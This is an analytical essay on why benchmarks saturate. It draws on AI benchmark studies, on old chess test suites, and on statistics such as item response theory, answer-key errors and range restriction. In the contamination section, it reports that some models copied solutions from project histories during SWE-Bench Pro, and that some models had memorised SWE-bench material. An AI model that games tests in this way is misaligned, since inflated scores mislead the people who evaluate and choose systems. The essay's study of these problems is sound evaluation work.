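The published values are also inconsistent with the 95% test that Akhtar and colleagues describe. They say that Humanity's Last Exam retains strong discriminative power, but its published *R* is 1.23, below the 1.96 threshold, so its top models would be indistinguishable by that test. The cut-off of 0.7 partly offsets the inflated noise. It corresponds to a gap of 1.9 ordinary standard errors on a test of 100 questions, which is close to the conventional threshold, and 6 on a test of 10,000. The index is therefore reasonable for small tests but counts large ones as saturated too readily.

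Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their results depend on the exponent and on the number of top models, *k*. The correlation in the table measures how similarly two settings rank the 60 benchmarks, and a value of 1 means the order is identical.

| Settings compared | Correlation of rankings | Benchmarks in the same bin |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 3 and *k* = 5 | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Exponent 0 and exponent 0.5 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
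| Exponent 1 and exponent 0.5 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

Switching to the full number of questions leaves the ranking much the same, but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stay in their bins. Akhtar and colleagues note that most of the others move to a neighbouring bin, and conclude that the ordering is stable. This supports using the index to compare benchmarks, but gives much less support to any count of saturated benchmarks, because a higher exponent lowers *S* for every benchmark whose top scores differ, and a lower exponent raises it.

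Other researchers set a fixed threshold for the gap between models' scores. *Benchmark^2* (2026) treats 0.02 as the smallest meaningful difference between two models, whatever the length of the test. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks from their comparison because the normalised gap between the best and the median model was below 0.05. Such rules are easy to apply, and they prevent a huge test from making a trivial difference look important. But on a test of 100 questions, a gap of 0.02 is two questions and could easily be due to chance. A good criterion would require a gap to be larger than the noise and large enough to matter.

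### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues started with the 190 benchmarks that major developers used in 61 reports on their models between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, used only text, and had clear scoring and reasonably current leaderboards. They added a few from highly cited papers and searched for others to fill gaps, for example in multilingual testing. A team of 23 researchers then recorded the properties of each benchmark, and a second person reviewed every entry.

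Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an *S* of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, rising from 42.9% of those released within the previous two years to 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average *S* was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest.

The difference between age groups is not statistically significant on its own. Age has one of the two most consistent effects in a regression that includes the other properties, but 60 benchmarks are not many for a model with about ten explanatory factors. The choice of benchmarks may also hide part of the trend. Developers tend to stop reporting scores on a test once it is saturated, so the old tests that still have current leaderboards may be unusually durable.

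The other consistent effect is that larger tests are less saturated, partly because of the formula. With scores of 0.93 and 0.90, *S* is 0.94 for a test of 100 questions, 0.56 for 10,000 and 0.003 for a million. Larger tests do distinguish smaller differences, so the advice to write longer tests is sound. But the correlation doesn't show that models take longer to reach top scores on a large test.

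The researchers also looked at several supposed safeguards:

- **Private test sets.** Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so hiding the questions should delay saturation. The study found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and Akhtar and colleagues reject the idea that hiding them helps. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if exactly two of the four were saturated, a 95% confidence interval for the rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. A large benefit could easily go unnoticed in such a small group.
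- **Open-ended answers.** The study compared 31 benchmarks on which models write their own answers with 28 on which they choose from given options. It found no meaningful difference. The two groups were similar in age and size, so this result is more informative, although a moderate effect is still possible.
- **Several languages.** Multilingual benchmarks were less often saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Akhtar and colleagues attribute most of the difference to age.
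- **Questions written by experts.** These benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. This is the most encouraging result, but experts may also choose harder subjects, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

None of these comparisons establishes a cause. The researchers observed each benchmark only once, using whatever scores its leaderboard contained. Akhtar and colleagues think age matters because developers repeatedly optimise their models for the same test. Older tests may also be easier, because they were written for weaker models. The 40 benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers in the key, were more often saturated than the other 20. But they were also 21 months older on average, and people may have looked harder for faults in tests that had stopped being useful.

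The study shows that, on many tests developers still report, the first and fifth models are at most a few points apart. Small improvements on those tests are weak evidence that one model is better than another. But "nearly half of AI benchmarks are saturated" is too strong a summary of the study, because the 60 benchmarks are not a random sample, the number 29 depends on the exponent, and the index counts some stagnant benchmarks as saturated.

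### When saturation is good news

Saturation can mean that models have learned to do the task. Akhtar and colleagues consider it good news if the benchmark is valid, measures a clearly defined ability and has top scores near a real ceiling. The worst case, in their view, is saturation on a test with known faults, because people may wrongly believe that models have mastered the ability.

CORE-Bench Hard shows how researchers can tell the difference. An AI agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper and has to reproduce its results. After scores neared the maximum, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined records of what the agents had done and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. In some tasks, for example, an agent could read the answer from a file of existing results without running the code. These problems had been hard to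 find earlier because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them.

The researchers then corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added new ones, for a total of 39. The best agent solved all of them, and several others solved 38. The top agents also scored close to the maximum on 19 further tasks, most of them from physics, engineering and economics, which the original test had barely covered or left out. The high scores were therefore not mainly due to the shortcuts, and the agents' ability carried over to new fields. But a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 91% on 39 tasks and 83% on 19, so these tests are too short to show that an agent almost never fails.

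Nadgir and colleagues also distinguish saturation of accuracy from saturation of the whole benchmark. Agents whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable still differed in efficiency and in how consistently they solved the same task across repeated runs. Five agents, each run five more times, succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence predicted success no better than chance.

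## Chess tests with fixed answers and why they gave out

Rating a chess program used to be slow. Schubert (2017), in *Lösung eines alten Problems*, recalls that in the days of dedicated chess computers someone had to carry out every game by hand, and that a rating accurate to within about 30 points takes many hundreds of games. To save time, testers gave each program a fixed set of positions, counted or timed its correct answers, and converted the result into an estimated rating. Over about two decades, the best programs became too strong for one set after another.

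### The Bratko–Kopec test

Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec designed the best-known set of 24 positions at the University of Edinburgh and published it in 1982. They wanted to show that programs lacked knowledge that strong players have. *Test, Evaluate, and Improve Your Chess* (Kopec and Terrie, 2013) explains that half of the positions are tactical, so a program can make up for missing knowledge by calculating. The other half call for a lever, a pawn move that offers an exchange of pawns to improve the player's own pawn structure or damage the opponent's. A lever may pay off only after many moves. Bratko and Kopec expected a program to find one only if it also won material within the program's search range.

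People had two minutes per position and could list up to four moves in order of preference. The correct move earned a full point if listed first, half a point if second, a third if third and a quarter if fourth. In *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated*, Benn and Kopec scored programs by time instead. They recorded each program's preferred move after 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds. A program that preferred the correct move at 120 seconds got a full point. If it had switched to another move by then, it got half a point if it last preferred the correct move at 90 seconds, a third if at 60 and a quarter if at 30.

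In the original study, scores roughly followed ratings. Novices could expect 5 points or fewer, and masters 15 to 19. But many programs outscored strong players who would probably have beaten them in a tournament. One likely reason is the two-minute limit. In a tournament, a master may spend twenty minutes on a critical position and almost no time on the next few moves. Bratko suggested another reason, which is that a program might find a good move in every position but still not play a good game, because the moves did not belong to the same plan.

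A table converted scores into ratings. A score of 9 to 12 meant a rating of 2000 to 2199, and 13 to 16 meant 2200 to 2399. Every score from 17 to 24 meant "2400+", so the test could not give a specific rating to anyone who solved more than two-thirds of it.

In 1993 Benn and Kopec gave the test to six commercial programs and compared the results with the Swedish rating list, which is based on hundreds of games per program. Four of the six were on the list.

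| Program | Score out of 24 | Rating from the test | Swedish rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Chess | 15 | 2300 | 2127 | 173 |
| Zarkov 2.5 | 13 | 2200 | 2018 | 182 |
| CM3000 | 13 | 2200 | 1938 | 262 |
| Excel 68000 | 12.25 | 2150 | 1915 | 235 |

The test overrated all four programs, but Benn and Kopec stressed that it put them in the same order as the list. They concluded that it was still good enough for a quick estimate and that adjusting the conversion table would fix the ratings. Subtracting 213 points would bring all four within 50 points of their Swedish ratings. But the matching order is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two of the four programs tied on the test, so a random ranking would agree with its result one time in twelve. Recalibration also wouldn't help at the top of the scale, where scores of 17 and 24 would still get the same rating.

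The six programs did much better than those of 1982. Benn and Kopec suggested that programs and hardware had improved, or that programmers had trained and tuned their programs on the 24 positions to score well. Kopec and Terrie later wrote that many programs had been trained on the set. Tuning may also explain why the test overrated programs, but their scores had been too high for their playing strength from the start.

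People could know the answers too. Many recognised position 15, from a famous game in which Bobby Fischer sacrificed his queen. Kopec and Terrie argue for keeping it because experience and education are part of a player's ability. That argument is reasonable for a person who has studied Fischer's games, since the same study helps in other positions, but it is weak for a program that has merely stored the answer.

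### Ratings with a built-in maximum

Fred Reinfeld's book *Win at Chess* (1945) supplied another popular test, 300 positions in which a short series of forceful moves wins. Deep Thought, the machine that beat David Levy in 1989, solved 297 of 299. Lang and Smith (1993) report in *A Test Suite for Chess Programs* that this led to claims that the best computers had become too strong for the set to test. Even a perfect program could have solved only two more positions. Reinfeld had written for human readers, and according to the website *Chess Tests* (1998), most such problems were too easy to test a program.

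Nielsen (1991) began building a test specifically for programs in 1984. He assigned points to each position so that the total would approximate a Swedish rating, and he added up to 40 points for a large library of opening moves. Lang and Smith compared his predictions for 46 computers with their actual ratings. The errors had a standard deviation of about 80 points, but the prediction for Deep Thought was 379 points too low. If the 80 points include Deep Thought, it accounts for nearly half of the total squared error, and the typical error for the others was closer to 58. Lang and Smith suspected that the test worked only within a narrow range of ratings. A test fitted to ordinary programs could thus be fairly accurate for them and still fail for the strongest program, whose rating was the hardest to estimate by other means.

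Some later tests, such as BT-2450 and BT-2630, were named after the highest rating they could give. Chris Whittington explained how to use these two in reply to a newsgroup question (Coons, 1996, *BT2450, BT2630*). A program gets up to 900 seconds for each of 30 positions, and any position it fails to solve counts as 900. Its rating is 2450 or 2630, depending on the test, minus its average time in seconds. On BT-2630, a program that solved everything instantly would get 2630, and one that solved nothing would get 1730. Another participant reported that the older test had become too easy for programs strong in tactics, so its makers replaced some positions and raised the maximum by 180 points.

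Whittington also warned that some programmers made their programs recognise positions from old tests and gave them special help in finding the answers. He thought even honest tuning could do harm. It is easy to make a program very good at finding winning combinations, but it may then play badly in the many positions that have none.

The maximum rating kept rising, to 2830 in 1997, 2930 in 2000 and 2950 in 2001. Schubert objected that the makers of these tests had found their formulas by trial and error. The 2930 test subtracted 1.5 points for every second of total solving time. Two programs that needed 120 and 240 seconds got ratings of 2750 and 2570, a gap of 180 points. Running the same programs on a computer half as fast would double both times and widen the gap to 360 points. In games, doubling a computer's speed raised a program's rating by only about 70 points.

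Schubert's own method, which he programmed in 2003, treats each position as a miniature game between two programs. If they solve it in *t*₁ and *t*₂ seconds, the first program's advantage in rating points is

*D* = 70 × log₂(*t*₂/*t*₁)

The usual Elo formula then converts *D* into a score. A program that needs 20 seconds against its rival's 40 has a *D* of 70 and scores 0.60, while the rival scores 0.40. Only the ratio of the times matters, so a slower computer doesn't change the result. If one program takes 34 seconds and the other fails within 300, the first must score between 0.78 and 1, and Schubert uses the midpoint, 0.89. If both fail, the position doesn't count.

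These scores feed into the same calculation that produces ratings from games, so the scale has no built-in maximum. However, positions that no program solves still contribute nothing, and if all programs solve a position almost at once, small differences in timing decide the result. The main limitation is that the method still measures how quickly a program solves problems, and it estimates playing strength well only if the positions are representative of real games.

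The WM-Test, a set of positions from the games of human world champions, appeared in 2001. Meiler (2005), in *Test suite "WM-Test"*, listed results for 308 engines and engine versions. Critics noted that some of its ratings were far from those earned in games, and that it showed much smaller differences between the best and worst programs than games did. Its makers responded that it measured "analysis strength", which was related to playing strength but need not equal it. Schubert thought this put the test beyond criticism but also made it pointless, because its purpose had been to predict playing strength.

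### Lang and Smith's 5,551 positions

Kevin Lang and Warren Smith, of the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, tried to prevent saturation by making a test very large and very hard. They scanned diagrams from about 25 sources, mostly chess books, and used a simple neural network to recognise the pieces, with a person correcting its mistakes. This produced 5,551 positions, including all those from *Win at Chess* and the Bratko–Kopec test. In the published version, Lang and Smith aimed for a difficulty at which no player, human or machine, would reach 80%.

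Lang and Smith guessed that 2 to 3% of the items were faulty because of misprints in the books, wrong analysis or their own typing errors. They could estimate the rate of typing errors because chess authors copy from one another, so 203 positions appeared more than once in the collection, for a total of 423 entries. The answers disagreed in four cases, two of them because of typing errors. Lang and Smith concluded that at least 1% of the answers were wrong because of typing errors, although two errors in 423 entries suggest about half that rate.

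The estimate of 2 to 3% leaves out most "cooks", which are alternative solutions as good as the intended one. Repeated testing had revealed 24 cooks and one wrong answer in *Win at Chess*. Based on such cases, the estimated share of positions with a cook was about 5%, and higher in less carefully prepared books.

Lang and Smith argued that a few faulty positions would not matter much while every program scored below 80%, because most failures would be the program's own mistakes. GNU Chess, a free program that they gave one minute per position, solved 2,555 positions, or 46%. Even if 3% of the positions were faulty, those could explain at most about one in eighteen of its 2,996 failures. Faulty positions would account for a larger share of failures as programs improved, but Lang and Smith hoped to have corrected many by then. They asked everyone who took the test to send in results and corrections.

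The argument is sound for comparing programs as weak as GNU Chess then was. The plan for correcting errors is less convincing. If a program fails more than half the test, its disagreement with the key gives little reason to suspect the key. Disagreements from strong programs are much better at pointing to errors, so most corrections would come only after the errors had begun to matter. The same happened later with CORE-Bench Hard, many of whose faults emerged only after agents neared the maximum score.

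The overall score also hid large differences between types of position. GNU Chess solved 71% of the *Win at Chess* positions, 18% of a set of hard positional problems and 16% of a set of 50 very hard combinations. With fifteen minutes per position instead of one, it solved 14 of the 50 combinations rather than 8. On three sets of positional, planning and endgame problems, its total rose only from 48 to 53 out of 144. Lang and Smith reported these changes as a 75% increase and a 3.5% improvement, but the first figure is relative (the gain was 12 percentage points) and the second is in percentage points. Extra time still appeared to help more with combinations. A large test could also show a programmer where a program was weak, even if its total score was a poor measure of playing strength.

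### Answers from weaker players

Several researchers had used an answer key that was much easier to produce, the moves that grandmasters chose in their games. Lang and Smith rejected it for two reasons. Many positions have more than one good move, so a program may lose marks for a move just as good as the grandmaster's. The test also cannot measure players stronger than the grandmasters who supplied the answers.

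If the grandmaster missed the best move, a program that finds it loses a mark, as it would for any errors by Stockfish in Epoch AI's puzzles. Past a certain point, a program can therefore score worse as it becomes stronger. Typing errors fall on easy and hard positions alike. A grandmaster's mistakes do more damage because they fall mostly on hard positions, where a stronger program is most likely to outperform a weaker one.

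A test's author can be a weaker player than some of the people who take it, because the author can choose the positions and analyse each for days, while the player has two minutes. A forced checkmate is also easy to check once someone has found it. Lang and Smith called themselves poor chess players, yet their collection contained combinations that would trouble a master. The limit is how well the author can verify the answers. This is much harder for positional play, where the answer often rests on a judgement that one side stands better.

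The Bratko–Kopec test supports this distinction. When Kopec and Terrie checked their answers by computer for the 2013 edition of their book, they acknowledged problems with two of the lever positions. In position 2, the expected pawn advance allows a strong queen move three turns later that leaves Black struggling. They kept the answer because they regarded the test as a historical document. In position 8, Kopec had earlier published what he believed was a winning plan for White, but the computer refuted it and found no other win. The expected move may still be the best available.

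ChessBase's *IM Daniel Kopec dies at 62* (2016) states that the test has lost its significance and lists the six positions hardest for computers. All six, including position 2, are levers. Some programs marked wrong on position 2 may have analyzed it better than the people who wrote the answer. In the 1993 trial, the programs scored 7 to 12 points on the twelve tactical positions and only 3 to 5 on the twelve levers. Correcting one answer would not close that gap, so the faulty position doesn't overturn the original finding.

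### Engines check the answers

In 1994 Marc-François Baudot posted eleven positions collected by Pierre Nolot, which he described in the title as ones computers couldn't solve. Chessprogramming wiki's *The Nolot Suite* records a later check by Bruce Moreland. He considered three of the answers to be confirmed wins, one of them only after his program had searched for 93 hours. Another position seemed to lead only to a draw. He thought no program had ever found the expected move in three others, and he couldn't say whether those were extremely difficult or wrong. A tester can't learn anything from a program's failure on such a position until someone establishes the answer, and it was no longer clear that people could.

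The Strategic Test Suite, which Dann Corbit and Swaminathan Natarajan began around 2008, returned to testing positional play. It has 1,500 positions in 15 themes, such as placing a knight on a secure square or deciding when to exchange pieces. The best move earns 10 points and good alternatives earn fewer, which partly addresses the problem of positions with several reasonable moves. In *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, jomega ran three engines on it. Stockfish 14 scored 84.7%, which the suite's formula converts to a rating of 3530. Lc0, an engine modelled on AlphaZero, scored 61.8%, for a rating of 2507.

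By the Elo formula, that gap would give Stockfish 99.7% of the points in a match, yet Lc0 was one of its closest rivals. The time limit is a likely cause, since less than a tenth of a second per position is too little for an engine that relies on a large neural network and examines far fewer positions than Stockfish. The test evidently did not measure the two engines' strength on the same scale.

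jomega then gave Stockfish three seconds per position, almost 40 times as long. It still rejected the listed best move in 220 positions, and in 67 of those its choice earned no points at all. In 1982 the natural conclusion would have been that the program lacked positional knowledge. With an engine far stronger than any person, the listed answer is at least as suspect. But three seconds of search proves nothing either, so each case needs a longer analysis. An engine can correct a key in this way, or write one, as Stockfish did for Epoch AI's puzzles. The answers are then only as reliable as the engine's analysis, which is ample for testing much weaker players but not for ranking engines of similar strength.

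Current test sets need regular maintenance. In April 2025, Karger asked in *Recommendation for difficult test suite* which test would challenge modern engines, and Peter Martan offered 256 positions. He had chosen them so that good engines would solve about 60 to 80% at 30 seconds per position, and he advised shorter times on faster computers. The set stays difficult partly because testers can shorten the time limit. Many of the positions are composed problems, built to have a single solution. However, some entries in the set carry notes such as "triple doubt", and Martan later pointed out that one answer omitted a second bishop move that was about as good as the first.

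The best solver that Martan named was Crystal, a variant of Stockfish, which solved 194 positions, or 75.7%. A related engine solved 212 with special settings that made it analyse several candidate moves in parallel. Such settings help an engine notice a surprising solution, but they usually weaken it in a game because it spends time on moves it will not play. A leading score on this set is therefore good evidence that an engine solves hard problems well, but weaker evidence that it would win a tournament.

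### What the suites are still used for

Old tests still work for weak machines. Collectors of dedicated chess computers use the *Colditz Test* from schach-computer.info, which has 30 tactical positions suited to machines rated up to about 1900, and calculate the ratings with Schubert's software. For top engines, people use fixed-answer tests mainly to find particular weaknesses and compare problem-solving ability, for example when they want an engine to analyse difficult positions.

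Programmers have also used test positions to tune their engines. Don Dailey and Larry Kaufman chose positions that their program Socrates II could already solve, assumed that solving them faster meant playing better, and adjusted its search to reduce the solving time. Socrates II won a major computer championship in 1993, which suggests that tuning on a test need not ruin a program but doesn't show that the tuning helped. Opinions on positional test sets are more guarded. In *Bishop Verses Knight EPD test suite*, a forum discussion of one part of the Strategic Test Suite, Corbit said he did not know how much value the positions would have for an engine.

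Bratko later did the reverse and used an engine to grade people. He and Matej Guid measured how much worse world champions' moves were than the engine's preferred moves, according to the engine's own evaluations. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, scored best. But the engine, Crafty, was rated no higher than 2620, below several of the champions it graded. ChessBase's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* reports that people questioned the ranking because of this, and that Guid and Bratko then repeated the analysis with other engines, including Rybka.

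## Why a proxy stops separating systems at the top

Chess test suites stopped separating strong programs partly because the programs could solve the positions easily and partly because some of the listed answers were wrong. AI benchmarks have both problems, along with two that don't come from individual questions. Their scores are only loosely related to ability, so they can't rank systems that are almost equal, and developers train and select systems to score well on them. Each problem needs its own remedy, since writing harder questions doesn't correct wrong answers, and correcting them doesn't help once the answers have leaked.

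### Easy questions

Item response theory is the statistical theory behind many school and admission exams. In its simplest version, the one-parameter model, the chance *P* of a correct answer depends only on the test-taker's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, *b*:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*)))

This is the Elo formula with the question as the opponent. One unit of ability equals about 174 rating points. *P* is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty and 0.982 when ability is four units higher.

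The information in an answer measures how precisely it locates the test-taker's ability. It is the square of the rate at which *P* changes with ability, divided by the variance of the answer. In this model the rate and the variance both equal *P*(1 − *P*), so the information does too:

*I* = *P*(1 − *P*)

In the Rasch model, the information a question gives about a system's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the system answers correctly. This is 0.25 when ability equals the question's difficulty and about 0.018 when ability is four logits higher, so one well-matched question gives about as much information as 14 of the easy ones.

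*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) gives the standard error of an ability estimate as 1 divided by the square root of the summed information from the questions. A hundred well-matched questions give a standard error of 0.2 units, and a hundred easy ones give 0.75. It would take more than 1,400 easy questions to reach 0.2.

The effect on scores is just as large. Suppose two systems are one unit apart in ability, and a test has 100 questions whose difficulty is halfway between them. On average, the systems will answer about 38 and 62 questions correctly. If they are instead four and five units above the difficulty, the averages are 98.2 and 99.3. The gap of 1.1 questions is smaller than its typical chance variation of 1.6. Questions that are far too hard provide equally little information, which is one way a test can stagnate at low scores.

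*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) includes models that each answered at least 171 of 180 questions correctly and differed by one answer. If chance affects two such models independently, the difference between their scores typically varies by about four questions.

Most tests mix easy and hard questions, so the best systems differ mainly on a few hard ones. A plain average gives those questions no extra weight. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used the results of 102 language models to estimate each question's difficulty and its discrimination, *a*, which measures how sharply the chance of success, *P*, rises with ability. With discrimination included, a question's information becomes *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). They then gave each new model the questions that were most informative at its level.

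Over the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 randomly chosen questions from HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, stopped rising. Its estimated ability on 500 selected questions kept rising, so the model was still improving even though its average accuracy no longer showed it.

This method can keep a test useful for longer but can't remove its limit. It assigned the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of the 102 models had solved, so it could not tell apart two newer models that differed only on those questions. The information estimates are also uncertain. According to *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), the usual calculation estimates that many questions provide almost no information, especially about the weakest and strongest models. Allowing for uncertainty about each question's difficulty largely avoids this problem, so a question that seems uninformative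 may still provide some information.

### Errors in the answer key

Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key and *p* the share of sound questions that a system solves. If the system loses the mark on every wrongly keyed question, the share of its failures that come from the key is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*))

If the answer key is wrong on 3% of a test's questions, a system that solves half of the sound questions fails 48.5% of the test through its own mistakes and 3% because of the key, so the key causes about 6% of its failures. A system that solves 99% of the sound questions fails 0.97% of the test through its own mistakes and 3% because of the key, so the key causes about 76% of its failures.

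| Sound questions solved | Score on the test | Failures caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 6% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 24% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 76% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 100% |

Errors in a benchmark's answer key hardly affect the ranking when they cost every system the same marks. They do more harm when some systems give the same wrong answers as the key. If 3% of the key's answers were wrong, a system that solved 99% of the sound questions and matched every error would score about 99%, while a system that answered everything correctly would score 97%.

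Systems often match faulty answer keys. In the sample of 300 GSM8K questions that Vendrow and colleagues checked, 27 were faulty, but removing or correcting them reduced the average model's errors only from 10.1 to 5.2. On average, the models had therefore lost marks on fewer than a fifth of the faulty questions, perhaps because an unclear question often has one natural reading. On SVAMP, another test of school maths, they lost marks on about half of the faulty questions. So the formula gives an upper limit, and the real share can be much lower.

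SWE-bench Verified is a prominent recent case. In each of its 500 tasks, a model receives a bug report and the code of a real software project and tries to fix the bug. Hidden tests then check the fix, in place of an answer key. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

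- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One required a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 7 had various other faults.

If no model could pass any of the 82 tasks, the ceiling would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score, and the faults would explain up to 82 of the top model's roughly 95 failures. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, so the faults probably explain fewer of the failures. The 59.4% figure also applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, whose tests may be too lenient instead.

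OpenAI recommended a harder set, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that set's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. By the time of this second audit, the best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to score 80.3%. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes, so the score overstates what the model could do on them. Overly strict tests on other tasks understate what it could do.

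### Comparing only the best

A proxy can rank systems well across a wide range of ability and still rank the best ones badly. Universities face a similar problem with entrance exams. They see how students do later only if they admit them, so they can check the exam only on people who did well in it. Exam results correlate less strongly with later success in this group than among all applicants, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

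Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give Thorndike's formula for estimating the correlation in the full group, ρ, from the correlation in the selected group, *r*:

ρ = (*S*/*s*)*r* / √(1 + *r*²(*S*²/*s*² − 1))

Here *S* is the standard deviation of the selection variable in the full group and *s* is its standard deviation in the selected group. With *u* for *s*/*S*, solving for *r* gives

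*r* = ρ*u* / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²*u*²)

Suppose a benchmark's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with ability among all systems, and the standard deviation of ability among the best systems is a quarter of that in the full group. In the full group, ability accounts for 0.64 of the variance in scores and everything else for 0.36. Among the best systems, the variance in ability is a sixteenth as large, so ability contributes only 0.04, while the other 0.36 stays the same. Ability then accounts for a tenth of the remaining variance, so the correlation falls to √0.1, or about 0.32.

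If abilities followed a normal distribution, this selection would keep only about the best one in 2,000. Keeping the top tenth instead would cut the spread to 41% of its original value and the correlation to 0.48, which is still a large drop.

A starting value of 0.8 is realistic. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.79 between them. Some of this correlation comes only from the models differing so much overall. In a study by Kearns that Zhu cites, controlling for model size lowered the average correlation on another leaderboard from 0.64 to 0.48.

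According to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people it selected. Likewise, a low correlation among the best models doesn't show that a benchmark is worthless, since it may still separate them from weak ones. But the low correlation is the relevant one for someone choosing between two leading models.

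Thorndike's formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter everywhere. Near a test's ceiling, scores flatten out, so the true correlation among the best systems may be even lower than the formula predicts.

### Training and selecting on the measure

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people try to use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

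In the regressional variant, the score equals the goal plus random noise, so picking the highest score also selects for luck. If scores correlate with ability at 0.8, a system that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 6.4 points above average in ability. Every imperfect proxy has this problem, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, because a tester who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them accordingly.

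The extremal variant occurs when the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds at extreme values. Nielsen's chess test had this weakness. It worked fairly well for ordinary programs but badly underrated Deep Thought.

In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Differences in those skills help make the same pupils do well or badly on different tests, so their scores correlate. If the training makes all the pupils equally skilled, the correlation weakens.

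In the adversarial variant, someone whose aims differ from the tester's exploits the measure. A tester wants to know which chess program is strongest, while a programmer may want a high score to advertise. Some programmers did this by making their programs recognise well-known test positions.

The damage from selecting high scorers depends on the kind of error in the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a score that equals the goal plus an error. The effect is weak if the error follows a normal distribution, but if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, higher scores go with worse results among the top scorers. A test with a maximum score limits the size of the error, but leaked answers have a similar effect because most systems gain little from them, while one may gain enough to take first place.

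A test is contaminated when its questions or answers have entered a system's training data, or when the system can look them up during the test. A developer can also fit a test too closely without contamination, by training on similar problems or by keeping whichever version scores best. This is legitimate and may improve the system, but it raises the score by more than the ability the test is meant to measure.

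OpenAI found direct evidence of contamination on SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task given only the task's ID. This proves that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not estimate how much this raised their scores.

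The line between leaked answers and knowledge is not always clear. In one task, the tests required a new parameter that the description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved the task after recalling when Django, the software being repaired, had introduced that parameter. A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered this too.

Copying during the test is easier to identify. Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

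A system that has only improved at the task should not agree more often with errors in a benchmark's answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used the results of 114 models to find likely errors in the answer keys of seven benchmarks. One leading reward model, a model that rates other models' answers, agreed with these likely errors 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land considers this consistent with either contamination or over-optimisation for the benchmark. The agreement rate can't show which, because a model trained on similar data could learn the same mistakes without seeing the test.

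It is unclear how much contamination contributes to saturation in general, because Akhtar and colleagues' comparison of public and private benchmarks included so few private ones.

### Telling the causes apart

A leaderboard alone rarely reveals the cause, but further tests can.

| Suspected cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | Add harder questions on the same ability | The best systems spread out |
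| Wrong keys | Have experts review the questions that the best systems fail | Many of the questions or answers are faulty |
| Range restriction | Add weaker systems | Agreement with other measures of the ability recovers |
| Leaked answers | Write new questions of the same kind and difficulty | Scores fall on the new questions |
| Too close a fit | Test the same ability in a different format | Scores hold on new questions of the same kind but fall in the new format |

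A tester should try harder questions before blaming range restriction, because adding weaker systems to the comparison also makes an easy test look useful again. Scores may fall on new questions because answers to the original test leaked or because the new questions are harder. If scores fall just as much for systems trained before the original test came out, leaked answers are not the reason.

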